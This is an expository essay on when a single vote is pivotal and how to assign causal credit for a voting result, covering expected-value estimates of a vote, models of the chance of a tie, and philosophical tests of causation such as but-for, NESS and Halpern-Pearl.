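# Whether a single vote matters in a near-tie, and how to divide credit for the result

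## What it means for one vote to decide a result

In a majority vote between two options, all the ballots together produce the result, and it is often unclear what any single ballot did. Economists and political scientists usually ask whether the result would have changed if that one vote had gone the other way. Philosophers of causation ask whether the vote was among the causes of the result, which may be a different question. Game theorists have devised several ways to divide influence or credit among the voters. These three approaches can disagree about the same ballot, even when the margin is only two or three votes.

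A vote is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different had that voter alone voted the other way. Suppose a committee of five, deciding by simple majority, passes a proposal 3–2. Each of the three supporters' votes was pivotal, because the proposal would have failed if any one of them had voted no. The order in which they voted makes no difference. Neither opponent's vote was pivotal, because switching it would only have made the result 4–1.

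Now suppose the score is 4–1. If one supporter switches, the remaining three are still enough to pass the proposal, so no single vote is pivotal. But if any two of the four had switched, the proposal would have failed. Each such pair is a *jointly decisive set*, a set of voters who would have changed the outcome had they all voted otherwise, even if no member could have done so alone. Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, builds a family of measures of voting power on this observation. Beisbart calls a pivotal voter "critical", and calls a group critical if its members could have changed the outcome by voting differently in some way. Groups pass this test rather easily, because a critical group stays critical no matter how many other voters join it, and the committee as a whole is therefore always critical.

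The *quota* is the number of votes needed to win, which is three in this committee. A *winning coalition* can mean everyone who voted for the winning option, or any set of voters large enough to win, whether or not they ever vote together. Napel (2017) uses the second meaning in *Voting Power*, a handbook chapter on measuring influence under voting rules, and singles out the *minimal winning sets*, the winning coalitions that would lose if any one member left. The committee has ten of these, one for each possible trio. At 3–2, the supporters form exactly one trio, so their option falls short of the quota if any of them drops out. At 4–1, the four supporters contain four trios, and each supporter belongs to three of them, so one complete trio remains if any one supporter drops out.

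The number of these sets grows quickly with the number of voters. *What caused what?* (2017), a paper on measuring causation in networks, uses an example with eleven voters. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is necessary, and only all six together are sufficient. If the result is 11–0, any six votes are sufficient, and each voter belongs to 252 different sets of six.

In both examples the votes have equal weight, so either all the winners are pivotal or none are. Under other rules, it can be that only some of them are. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine yes votes from fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent ones. If all fifteen vote yes, only the five permanent members are pivotal, because a no from any of them would have been a veto.

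"Pivotal" has two meanings in the literature. Napel uses it as a synonym for "crucial", "critical" and "decisive". But the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik call a voter "pivotal" if their vote brings the tally up to the quota when votes are taken in some order. That vote is better called the *completing vote*, because a 4–1 result has one in every order but has no pivotal vote in Napel's sense.

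### More votes than the result needed

Philosophers use the term *overdetermination* for cases where more than enough causes were present to produce an effect. In the stock example, which Schaffer (2003) discusses at length in *Overdetermining Causes*, two vandals throw rocks that shatter a window at the same instant. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so neither was necessary. In *preemption*, one rock arrives first and breaks the window, which the other would otherwise have broken a moment later. Preemption is awkward for the view that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about how his theory handled preemption led David Lewis, whose theory of this kind is the best known, to revise it fairly radically.

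Votes are only partly like the rocks, because each rock could break the window alone, whereas no single vote can carry a proposal that needs three. At 4–1, the redundancy lies in overlapping groups of three yes votes, any of which would have been enough. A conclusion about the rocks therefore does not automatically apply to votes. It is also not obvious which of the two patterns a vote fits. Brennan and Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Voting and Causal Responsibility*, point out that a roll call, in which members declare their votes one after another, looks like preemption, while simultaneous ballots look like overdetermination. Which description fits depends on whether the order of votes matters.

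So far, "the outcome" has meant which option won. If it meant the exact tally, every vote would be necessary, including the vote against, because removing any one would change the 4–1 score. Schaffer rejects defining ordinary events this precisely, borrowing a point from Lewis. If the slightest difference in how a murder happens makes it a different event, then a hound baying in the distance becomes one of its causes.

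### Ties, coins and staying at home

The committee of five cannot tie if everyone votes. Most electorates can, and then "had that voter voted otherwise" turns out to be ambiguous. A voter who switches sides moves the margin by two. A voter who stays at home moves it by one. Suppose that option J beats option K, and that a coin toss settles any tie:

| Actual result | If one J voter had stayed at home | If one J voter had switched to K |
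|---|---|---|
| Tie, and J wins the toss | K wins by one | K wins by two |
| J wins by one | Tie, then a toss | K wins by one |
| J wins by two | J wins by one | Tie, then a toss |
| J wins by three | J wins by two | J wins by one |

After a one-vote win, a J voter can say "K would have won had I switched" but only "K might have won had I stayed at home". A two-vote win is a borderline case, because no single voter could have guaranteed a different winner, but any J voter could have forced a coin toss by switching. Brennan and Sayre-McCord include such cases by using "pivotal" broadly, for any case in which one person's voting behaviour could influence who wins. This broad use is sensible for most purposes, as long as one remembers that in some of these cases a different choice would have given only a half chance of a different result.

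The chance that a vote is pivotal also depends on what voting is compared with. *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Usher, 2011) compares it with abstaining. A vote can then be pivotal in two ways. If the other votes are split equally, the vote can break a tie that the coin would have settled against the voter's party. If the voter's party is one vote behind, the vote can create a tie that the coin settles in the party's favor. Each case requires the coin to land a particular way, so the chance of being pivotal is half the chance that the other votes are tied or leave the party one behind.

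*Casting the decisive vote*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares voting one way with voting the other. If the other votes are tied, the choice settles the election. If one candidate is ahead by a single vote, the choice is "worth half an election", but either candidate could be ahead, so the two cases together have about the same expected effect as a tie. The resulting figure is twice Usher's, but the two don't conflict because they apply to different decisions. Someone deciding whether to vote should compare voting with abstaining, while a committee member who is certain to vote should compare yes with no.

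Attendance also affects whether a vote is pivotal. Suppose one of the four supporters had missed the meeting, leaving a score of 3–1. If the committee needs three yes votes however many members attend, each remaining supporter is now pivotal. If it needs only more yes votes than no votes, each is also pivotal, because a single switch would produce a 2–2 tie. None of them was pivotal when all four supporters were present.

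### The 10,000 lives

That oddity becomes a puzzle when the vote has important consequences. Suppose the committee's proposal will save 10,000 lives if it passes and none if it fails. If it passes 3–2, each supporter can truthfully say that 10,000 people would have died without their vote. If each gets credit for everything that depended on their vote, the three together are credited with saving 30,000 people, although only 10,000 were saved. If it passes 4–1, nothing depended on any one vote, so by the same rule the supporters get no credit, even though the same 10,000 people were saved.

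In a large election the overcounting is enormous. If a vote passes by 500,001 to 500,000, the winning voters' credits add up to a little over five billion lives, while with a comfortable majority they again add up to zero.

These accounts have stranger implications if anyone acts on them. Persuading a fourth committee member to support the proposal makes its passage more secure, which is surely what a person who cares about the 10,000 would want, but under these accounts it leaves no supporter with any credit. An altruist who wanted to maximise the number of lives that individual voters could claim to have saved would try to keep the contest as close as possible and then win it by one vote. People who care about a result instead lobby every member they think they can persuade, even after the third has agreed.

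When the proposal passes 3–2, each supporter can correctly say that, given the other four votes, 10,000 people would have died without theirs. The problem arises when someone reads "10,000 would have died without my vote" as "I am owed credit for 10,000 lives" and then adds up the supporters' credits, even though each claim takes the other votes as given. One could stop adding the credits, or stop treating the result's dependence on a vote as credit for the result. One could also require the credits to total 10,000 whenever the proposal passes, by any margin, and look for a fair way to split them, but one would have to calculate whether a voter's expected benefit then stays the same.

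### What "did my vote matter?" asks

Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by the question "did my vote matter?" One of the four supporters in a 4–1 vote may be asking whether their vote changed the result. To answer that, we compare the actual result with what it would have been if that one vote had been different, which we can work out from the tally once the rules for ties are fixed.

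The same supporter may instead want to know whether the vote was among the causes of the result. The answer depends not only on the tally but also on whether a cause has to be necessary for its effect. *Responsibility and blame* observes that no individual vote is a cause at 11–0 under the simple *but-for test*, which counts something as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Brennan and Sayre-McCord describe a similar split among writers on voting. The standard rational-choice account treats a vote as causally effective only if it is pivotal, while the philosopher Alvin Goldman and the political theorist Richard Tuck think it enough that the vote belongs, in the appropriate way, to a set of votes sufficient for victory. Tuck compares this to a police officer who shoots a robber dead while a second officer stands ready to fire if the first one misses. The first officer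 killed the robber, even though the robber would have died anyway. Schaffer raises another possibility in the case of the two rocks, that the throws caused the breakage together and neither did so individually.

Establishing that a vote caused the result does not settle how much credit it earns. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) distinguishes whether something was a cause from its *degree of responsibility*, which is zero for anything that was not a cause and a positive number up to one for a cause. Each voter has a separate degree, and the degrees need not add up to any particular total. A *share of credit*, by contrast, is a portion of one fixed whole, so a larger share for one voter leaves less for the rest. The 10,000-lives puzzle is about shares, and it is much less clear that it is about degrees.

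### Before the count and after it

The answer also depends on whether the question is asked before or after the vote. Before the committee meets, a member can only estimate the chance of being pivotal. If each of the other four is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest, they split 2–2 in six of the sixteen possible cases, so the chance is three in eight. This is the member's score on the Penrose–Banzhaf index, one of the two best-known measures of voting power. The member's own choice does not affect this chance. As Beisbart remarks, a voter cannot decide not to make a difference, because if the others are evenly split, the fifth vote settles the matter whichever way it goes. After the count, the vote either was or was not pivotal, so there is no longer a chance to estimate.

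In a large electorate, the chance of one vote being pivotal, as estimated before the count, is small. Usher imagines a million other voters, with the left party sure to get between 48 and 52 per cent and every result in that range equally likely. The chance of a tie is then 1 in 40,000, and a vote, compared with an abstention, has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being pivotal. If the left party wins by 15,000 votes, nobody was pivotal, but that does not show that the estimate was wrong or that voting was foolish. The estimate is relevant to deciding whether to vote and how much trouble to take over the choice, and what the vote actually did can be judged after the count.

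Every member of a body can have zero chance of being pivotal, even though the body makes decisions by vote. Beisbart discusses an example due to G. Wilmers, again with five voters and simple majority rule. Exactly two or exactly three yes votes never occur, and the twelve remaining patterns of votes are equally likely. This might happen if members talked beforehand and always avoided a close split. A vote is pivotal only when the split is 3–2, so no member ever has a pivotal vote. Moshé Machover, whom Beisbart quotes, thought it "would be absurd to claim that every voter here is powerless". By Beisbart's definition of a critical group, any pair of these voters could have reversed the result in six of the twelve patterns.

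## The view that a vote matters only if it could change the result

In most elections, the same side wins whether or not a given person votes. On the but-for view, anything that would happen either way is irrelevant to deciding whether to vote. If a proposal will pass with or without one member's support, its benefits give that member no reason to vote for it, and only the trouble of voting is left to consider. A vote can therefore do some good only if it has a chance of changing the result.

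The philosopher Zach Barnett, in *Utilitarianism and Voting* (2024), imagines three students voting on a change to their class. Two have already voted the same way, which settles the result, but they urge the third to vote anyway because it is a civic duty, a chance to express a preference and a share in a winning effort. Barnett would forgive the third student for being unmoved. Those may be good reasons to vote, but they would hold even if voting could never affect anything, and a person who votes to get a policy adopted wants a different kind of reason.

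The economist Anthony Downs gave the view its standard form in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). He assumed that citizens vote for the party they expect to benefit them most, and that elections exist to select a government. In his model, voting is rational only if it serves that purpose. A man who votes for party B to prevent his wife's tantrum may have a sensible personal reason, but Downs classes the vote as politically irrational. If a single vote in a large electorate is, in Downs's words, "lost in a sea of other votes", a citizen gains almost nothing by learning which party is better, and the model leaves it unclear why anyone votes.

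In *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (1968), the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook thought it bizarre that a theory meant to explain political behaviour concluded that voting is usually irrational. They added a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, which a voter gets whoever wins. If D is large enough, voting is rational however small the chance of changing the result. A 2006 retrospective on the paper concedes that this raised the question of whether the theory had made rationality a tautology, since a suitable D can justify any vote. It also explains that the original aim was to show that people respond sensibly to how competitive an election is. D has to be left out when asking whether a vote matters through its effect on the result.

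### The expected value of a vote

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) gives the usual formula, which in words is:

expected value of voting = p × (value difference) − cost

Here p is how much the vote raises the better candidate's chance of winning. The value difference is how much more good that candidate would do than the rival, and the cost is mostly the voter's time.

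Some of the best recent estimates of p come from the 2024 US presidential election. Eric Neyman's *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election* (2024) derives them from Nate Silver's forecast about two months before polling day. In Silver's simulations, an extra percentage point on Kamala Harris's margin in Pennsylvania raised her chance of becoming president by about two percentage points, from 47.7 to 49.6 per cent. One point in Pennsylvania was about 68,000 votes, so each additional vote raised her chance by about 1 in 3.4 million. Voters in safe states have far less influence, because if California were close, the other states would already have decided the election. The Monkey Cage's *Why it can be rational to vote* (2018) puts the chance of one vote changing the result there below 1 in a billion.

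Suppose that the better candidate would be worth $33 billion more to the country, and that voting takes $15 worth of someone's time.

| Voter | p | p × $33 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2024 | 1 in 3.4 million | about $9,700 |
| Typical swing state, 2024 | 1 in 6 million | $5,500 |
| Average US voter, 2024 | 1 in 28 million | about $1,200 |
| Safe state such as California | under 1 in 1 billion | under $33 |

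The vote is easily worth $15 to a Pennsylvanian who cares equally about everyone, but not to a selfish one. The $33 billion comes to about $97 for each of some 340 million Americans, and a 1 in 3.4 million chance of $97 is worth about three thousandths of a cent. Much of the disagreement about whether voting is rational is therefore about whose benefits to count.

Few people are entirely selfish or entirely impartial. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Barnett quotes, thinks a typical person values their own life at least thousands of times more than a stranger's. If the Pennsylvanian gives other people's interests a thousandth of the weight of their own, the $9,700 shrinks to less than $10 and no longer covers the cost. Barnett replies that people can be altruistic when they think about politics, even if they are not at other times.

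The voter might also be wrong about which candidate is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman argue that if individual votes can do a lot of good, they can also do a lot of harm. A voter with a 60 per cent chance of picking the better candidate should multiply the benefit by 0.6 − 0.4, or one fifth, which reduces the Pennsylvanian's figure to about $1,900. The benefit falls to zero if the chance is only 50 per cent.

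Estimates of p also change as information comes in. A week before the 2024 election, Neyman repeated the calculation and got about 1 in a million for Pennsylvania, because the race was still close and had less time left to change. Gelman, Silver and Edlin also made their estimates a week before the 2008 election, and found about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote was most likely to matter (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2012).

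*Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer people who feel that chances this small should count as zero. If each of many components in many nuclear reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and engineers ignored every risk that small, there would soon be a catastrophe. A rule of ignoring all tiny probabilities is clearly too crude, though the example doesn't prove that expected value is the right guide for every one of them.

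### Two ways to calculate the chance of a tie

Silver's forecast rests on polls and past elections. Theorists often start from a much simpler model, in which n = 2m + 1 voters choose between two options. One voter's choice is pivotal if the other 2m voters split evenly.

Suppose first that each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. There are 2^(2m) equally likely patterns of votes, and C(2m, m) of them are even splits, where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of 2m. So

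chance of being pivotal = C(2m, m) / 2^(2m) ≈ √(2/(πn))

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula for large factorials. With 11 voters the exact chance is 252/1,024, or 0.246. With 1,001 voters it is about 0.025. An electorate has to be four times as large to halve the chance.

Now suppose instead that nobody knows how popular the proposal is. Each voter says yes with the same probability s, and s could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. For a particular s, the chance of an even split is C(2m, m) × s^m × (1 − s)^m. To average this over all values of s, one integrates s^m × (1 − s)^m from 0 to 1, which gives m! × m!/(2m + 1)!. Since C(2m, m) is (2m)!/(m! × m!), almost everything cancels:

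chance of being pivotal = 1/(2m + 1) = 1/n

The same result can be shown without calculus. Suppose each of the other 2m voters draws a random number between 0 and 1 and votes yes if it is below s. Since s is drawn in the same way, it is equally likely to hold any position, from lowest to highest, among the 2m + 1 numbers. Every tally from 0 to 2m yes votes is therefore equally likely, so the probability of an even split is 1/n.

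A third calculation gives the most extreme result. Suppose everyone knows that each voter favours the proposal with probability 0.6.

| Assumption about the other voters | 11 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Each votes yes with probability 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.025 |
| Support unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Each votes yes with probability 0.6 | 0.201 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In a committee of 11, the chance that one vote decides the result differs little whether each other member votes yes with probability 0.5 or 0.6. In an electorate of 1,001, that chance is several hundred million times greater at 0.5 than at 0.6, because the total of many independent votes usually falls close to its average. At 0.5, the average among the other 1,000 voters is 500 yes votes, which is exactly a tie. At 0.6, the average is 600 and the total will usually be within about 15 of it, while a tie is more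 than six times that distance away.

Both coin models treat the level of support as known, so the only uncertainty left is the luck of individual tosses, which averages out in a large group. In a real election most of the uncertainty is about the level of support itself. Polls might be off by three points, and that error would apply to thousands of voters at once. When this kind of uncertainty dominates, the chance of a tie is roughly f/n, where n is the number of voters and f is the height of the forecaster's probability curve for the vote share at exactly one half. A curve spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a height of 1. If it is spread evenly from 40 to 60 per cent instead, the height is 5 and the chance is about 5/n. Usher's example has a million voters and a vote share between 48 and 52 per cent, so the height is 25 and the chance is 25 in a million, or 1 in 40,000, as Usher reports.

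This also explains a notorious figure from Jason Brennan (not the Geoffrey Brennan of *Voting and Causal Responsibility*). He took the $33 billion candidate, the 122 million voters of the 2004 US presidential election, and a 50.5 per cent chance that each voter supports the better candidate, and calculated the expected value of a vote as $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett points out that changing 50.5 to exactly 50 raises the answer to more than a million dollars. At 50.5 per cent, the model also makes a win or a tie for the trailing candidate less likely than 442 successive one-in-a-million coincidences. That is implausible, since candidates with a one-point lead sometimes lose.

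### Barnett's lower bound

Barnett wanted an estimate that does not depend on choosing one of these models. The argument compares voting with staying at home, and calls a vote "decisive" if it breaks a tie or creates one. A fair tiebreak would give the better candidate half a chance anyway, so a decisive vote in this sense is worth half the value difference. (The estimates of p in the previous examples need no such halving, because they already measure the change in the chance of winning.)

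Write N for the number of citizens, b for the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, c for the cost of voting and d for the chance of being decisive. The total benefit is b × N, and voting is worthwhile if ½ × b × N × d is greater than c. Two conditions are together enough to guarantee this:

- b is more than twice c.
- d is at least 1/N.

A larger electorate makes each vote less likely to be decisive, but more people benefit if it is, so population size cancels out of the vote's expected benefit. Gelman's blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) gives the resulting rule of thumb: voting does net good roughly when the average citizen would gain more from the better candidate winning than the voter gives up by voting.

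The condition on benefits is often easy to meet. Barnett notes that US federal tax revenue is about $10,000 per citizen per year, so a candidate who would spend it 5 per cent more efficiently is worth $500 to each of them. The condition on d needs more work. Barnett derives it from three assumptions:

- The trailing candidate has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning.
- If the leading candidate fails to get a majority, there is at least an even chance that the leader comes within ten percentage points of the opponent.
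- The leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the votes as to get any particular smaller share. Barnett calls this "Partial Unimodality", and it holds whenever the forecast has a single peak on the leader's side.

Suppose there are a million other voters. By the first two assumptions, there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the leader gets between 45 and 50 per cent of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible tallies, so their average probability is at least 5 per cent divided by 50,000, or one in a million. By the third assumption, a tie is at least as likely as any other tally in the range, so its probability is also at least one in a million. More generally, if the trailing candidate has a chance u of winning, d is at least 10u/N, which comes to 5/N in an evenly matched election. In Brennan's example, a vote is worth about $135 even if d is only 1/N.

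Barnett supports the assumption that upsets are usually narrow with evidence from US Senate races between 2010 and 2018. The leader in the polls lost twelve of these races, eleven of them by less than ten points. The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar result independently in *Casting the decisive vote* without this assumption. He needs only a forecast with a single peak, but he gets a weaker bound of 2u/n, where u is the chance of an upset and n is the number of other voters. With a 10 per cent chance of an upset, Ord's bound is 1/(5n), which is a fifth of Barnett's but still rules out anything like Brennan's figure.

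### When a forecast has two peaks

Both bounds assume that a tie does not fall between two more likely results. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem* (Liron and Enoch 2023) accepts the rest of Barnett's argument but disputes this assumption. Suppose a candidate called Daisy is polling at 52 per cent, but pollsters have struggled to reach one group of voters. Daisy will get about 52 per cent if they have solved the problem and about 48 if they have not. A result of exactly 50 is then less likely than 48, which violates Partial Unimodality.

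Liron and Enoch offer three more cases with the same shape. A terrorist attack just before the election might move 4 per cent of voters to the other candidate. A religious leader who controls 4 per cent of the vote might change sides. Or a poll showing a close race might bring out members of a minority who usually stay at home. Barnett suggested to them that the chance of a decisive vote would still be at least 1/N in elections where the possible error is about the same size as the leader's advantage. If Daisy were polling at 54 per cent, for example, losing 4 per cent of the vote would put the second peak at the tie. Liron and Enoch are not sure how many real elections are like this. The minority-voter case cannot be one of them, because its large error occurs only when the leader's advantage is small.

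They don't claim to know how common such cases are. Polls make systematic mistakes, as in 2016, when they reached too few white voters without college degrees, but a mistake that can be described afterwards need not have produced a two-peaked forecast beforehand. Their only graph of an actual forecast is Silver's for the 2014 Senate elections. It shows that the Republicans were more likely to finish with 49 or 50 seats than with 51, although 52 was the most likely total. This is weak evidence about a tie because it counts seats across many contests, whereas Barnett's assumption is about vote shares in one.

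A forecast with two peaks can also leave the chance of a tie above 1/N. Suppose Daisy is equally likely to be heading for 52 or 48 per cent of the vote, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of one percentage point around each. Partial Unimodality fails badly, since 48 is nearly four times as likely as 50. Yet the chance of a tie is still about 5.4/N, because the two peaks overlap in the middle. If the typical error is only half a point, the chance drops to about 0.03/N. It falls below 1/N once the typical error is less than roughly 0.7 of a point. So Liron and Enoch's cases defeat Barnett's conclusion, and not just one of its assumptions, only if the forecaster could predict the result very precisely after learning which scenario was true. Silver's 2024 forecast for Pennsylvania had a typical error of 5.3 points in the margin, or about 2.7 in the vote share. That figure combines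 all sources of error, so it doesn't show how narrow each peak would be, but a typical error of under a point seems optimistic.

Barnett also suggested that voters rarely know where the dips are. Liron and Enoch tentatively reply that uncertainty about a forecast's shape may differ in kind from uncertainty about the result, and that a voter perhaps shouldn't just mix the two. But a voter who thinks a dip is possible without knowing where it is seems to have no option except to average over the possibilities, which tends to fill the dip in. Liron and Enoch's stronger point is that some voters know a lot about their own district and should use what they know.

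Barnett restated the argument in 2024, still assuming a single peak and not mentioning Liron and Enoch. Barnett also assumes that the trailing candidate has at least a 15 per cent chance of winning, and less than a 1 per cent chance of winning by twenty points or more. With 1,001 voters, this leaves a probability of at least 14 per cent spread over 101 tallies. The tie is the most likely of these, so d is at least about 1.4/N. To support the single peak, Barnett links to the same article by Silver from which Liron and Enoch took their graph.

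### Credit once the votes are in

With 99 per cent of Pennsylvania's votes counted in 2024, Donald Trump led Kamala Harris there by about 129,000, so no single ballot in the state could have changed the result. It may seem odd to tell voters that each of their votes was worth $9,700 and then that none of them changed anything.

A defender of the but-for view can say that the $9,700 was an average over the ways the election might have gone. In nearly all of them the vote achieves nothing, and in about one in 3.4 million it decides the presidency. All the value of voting comes from the near-ties, and nobody knows before an election whether it will be a near-tie.

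This answer also applies to the fourth supporter in the 10,000-lives puzzle. Suppose that the proposal needs three yes votes and has three supporters, who each independently have a 10 per cent chance of missing the meeting. It passes only if all three turn up, which has a probability of 0.729. Recruiting a fourth, equally reliable supporter raises this to 0.948, saving about 2,190 lives in expectation. Most likely, all four will turn up and none of their votes will be pivotal. Recruiting the fourth is still right, and the but-for view explains why if it is applied to the decision to recruit rather than to the final tally.

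The overcounting at 3–2 needs a different reply. Each supporter's claim to have saved 10,000 lives takes the other four votes as given, and the but-for view doesn't imply that such claims can be added up. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar point about voting power before the vote, which "is not a constant-sum quantity". In a committee of nine voting by fair coins, each member has a 0.273 chance of being pivotal, and these chances add up to about 2.5. If one member picked at random decided instead, the chances would add up to exactly one, but each member's chance would fall to 1/9.

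These replies work well for decisions, but they are much less helpful for assigning responsibility after a win by three votes. Suppose a council of eleven votes 7–4 to close a hospital. If any one of the seven had switched, the hospital would still have closed, 6–5. Each of the seven can therefore truthfully tell the patients, "My vote made no difference." Under the but-for test, applied to one vote at a time, none of them is answerable for the closure. But the hospital closed because these seven people voted to close it, and the patients would reasonably want to know which of them is answerable.

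One could judge the councillors by the expected effect of their votes. The seven supporters would then be as answerable as if they had won 6–5, which seems fair, since none of them controlled the margin. But if all eleven votes were equally hard to predict, the four opponents were as likely to be pivotal as the seven supporters, and their expected effects differ only in direction. That difference is enough to judge who chose well or badly, given what they knew. But the judgment would be the same if the closure had been defeated, so it doesn't identify who brought the closure about.

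Antognini, in an essay on the chance of casting a decisive vote, concludes that any wider win is caused by "the aggregate behavior of the group" and not by any individual. A defender of the but-for view can agree, since the hospital would have stayed open if two of the seven had switched. But the view does not explain how to attribute the group's effect to its individual members, which is largely why Goldman and Tuck look for a test that can count a vote as a cause even when it is not pivotal.

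## The view that every vote for the winner is a cause

The council that closed its hospital by seven votes to four needed six votes to do it. Any six of the seven votes for closure would have been just enough, and every vote in that group of six would have been essential. Philosophers and legal scholars have built tests of causation on this pattern, and by those tests each of the seven votes was a cause of the closure, although none was pivotal. A councillor who said "My vote made no difference" would be right, but that doesn't rule out the vote as a cause.

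### Essential to a group that was large enough

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a common kind of cause, which works as part of a larger condition. The cause is insufficient by itself but necessary to that condition, while the condition as a whole is unnecessary for the result but sufficient to bring it about. Philosophers call such a cause an *INUS condition*, after the initials of the four adjectives. Suppose that the council votes 11–0 and the quota is still six. Any one vote can be grouped with five others. The vote is insufficient by itself, but it is a necessary part of the group because the other five would fall short. The group is sufficient because it meets the quota, but it is unnecessary because a different six would also have met it. All eleven votes are therefore INUS conditions of the result.

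The legal scholar Richard Wright worked out a similar test in 1985, developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. *Are Citizens Causally Responsible for Voting Outcomes?* (Nick 2021) explains the test with one of Wright's examples. Five units of pollution are just enough to injure someone, and seven polluters each release one unit at the same moment. The injury would have happened without any one of them, so under the but-for test nobody caused it. But the first polluter's unit and any four others are together enough for the injury, and those four alone are not. The same is true of each polluter's unit, so under the NESS test all seven caused the injury. An 11–0 vote works in the same way, with groups of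 six in place of groups of five.

"Necessary" is a much weaker requirement here than in the but-for test. A vote only has to be necessary for some group of votes to be large enough, even if the result would have been the same without it. By this test, none of the four opponents caused the closure, because any set of votes that was enough to close the hospital would still be enough without the no votes.

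The weak point of the NESS test is the word "sufficient". In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern objects that Wright never properly defines it. Suppose Pamela drinks tea that Claire has poisoned, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The shot killed her, but the poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set for her death. Wright answers that the set must also include her being alive when the poison took effect, which she wasn't. Halpern replies that this condition adds nothing to the set's sufficiency, because someone who has drunk the tea will end up dead whether or not the poison gets the chance to act. It is also unclear where to stop adding conditions, since the set might also need to include her having no natural immunity and nobody giving her an antidote.

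This difficulty mostly doesn't arise in elections, because the voting rule sets how many votes are enough. But whether a seventh yes vote, cast after the sixth, resembles the poison depends on whether the order of votes matters.

### Changing the other votes

Halpern and Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, took a different route. They describe a situation by a set of variables, such as how each councillor voted, and equations that fix the result from those variables. They then ask whether the result would depend on a particular vote if some of the other votes had been different. In their 2005 version, the test of one yes vote at 11–0 goes like this:

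1. Check that the voter did vote yes and that the proposal did pass.
2. Switch five of the other votes, which makes the score 6–5. Now switch the vote under test as well. The score becomes 5–6 and the proposal fails.
3. Restore the vote under test. The proposal has to pass again, and it has to pass however many of the five imagined switches one keeps. It does, by some score between 6–5 and 11–0.

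All eleven votes pass, so all eleven are causes. Part of the third step matters little for votes but a great deal when two people throw rocks at a bottle. If the first rock shatters the bottle just before the second arrives, the second throw still passes step two, because the shattering would have depended on it if nobody had thrown the first rock. To rule out the second throw, Halpern and Pearl allow facts about what really happened to be held fixed during step three. If we imagine that the first rock was never thrown, but hold fixed the fact that the second rock didn't hit the intact bottle, the bottle survives even though the second person throws, so the second throw was not a cause.

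Whether a vote counts as a cause can depend on which alternatives the model includes. In Halpern's pollution case, one defendant discharges 15 units, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. The same numbers could describe two shareholders who both vote yes on a motion that needs 14 votes. If the larger shareholder has to cast all 15 votes the same way, the smaller one's 13 can never change the result, because the motion passes with the 15 and fails without them. If the larger shareholder could have split the holding and cast only four votes in favour, the other 13 would then have been essential, so they count as a cause. Halpern thinks the model should reflect the options the larger party really had. That seems right, though it means that two people who agree about the tally can disagree about the causes because they disagree about those options.

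Halpern later came to think that the 2005 version permits too many imagined changes. In the revised definition, from *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015), everything except the suspected cause must either keep its actual value or follow from the equations, so one can no longer switch five other votes to see whether the sixth matters. At 11–0, no single vote is a cause. Any six votes together are, because the proposal would have failed if all six had gone the other way, and each of the six is "part of a cause". In the hospital vote, every pair of supporters is a cause. In both votes, the causes are the smallest jointly decisive sets.

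With eleven voters and a quota of six, the tests give these answers about the votes on the winning side:

| Test | 11–0 | 7–4 | 6–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | No single vote is a cause | No single vote is a cause | Each vote is a cause |
| INUS and NESS | Each vote is a cause | Each vote is a cause | Each vote is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | Each vote is a cause | Each vote is a cause | Each vote is a cause |
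| Halpern, 2015 | Any six votes together are a cause | Any two votes together are a cause | Each vote is a cause |

The last row differs less from the others than it appears to, since Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes. But the revised definition keeps the distinction between a win that needed every vote and a win that had votes to spare, which the middle rows lose.

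Halpern also shows that a part of a cause can become a full cause if the model records how the result came about. Suppose the model of the hospital decision has separate entries for "closed by exactly six votes", "closed by exactly seven" and so on. The revised definition lets us hold "exactly six" at its actual value, false, while one supporter switches to no. The hospital then stays open, so the supporter's vote is a cause by itself. Awkwardly, a vote against closure also becomes a cause of closure, because the hospital stays open if an opponent switches to yes while "exactly eight" is held false. A model that records only the votes and the decision avoids this, and it is hard to see what the extra entries add unless someone cares about the exact score.

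### Goldman's argument for voting

Goldman used this broader idea of a cause to argue that citizens have a moral reason to vote. Mladenović and Vasić (2024), in *A New Solution to the Rational Voter Paradox*, retell his main example, in which ten friends push a car out of a snowbank when three could have managed it. The driver would not tell any of them that their push did nothing. In Goldman's view, each push had some causal influence and each friend deserves some thanks. Likewise, each vote for the winner is a partial cause of the victory, whatever the margin.

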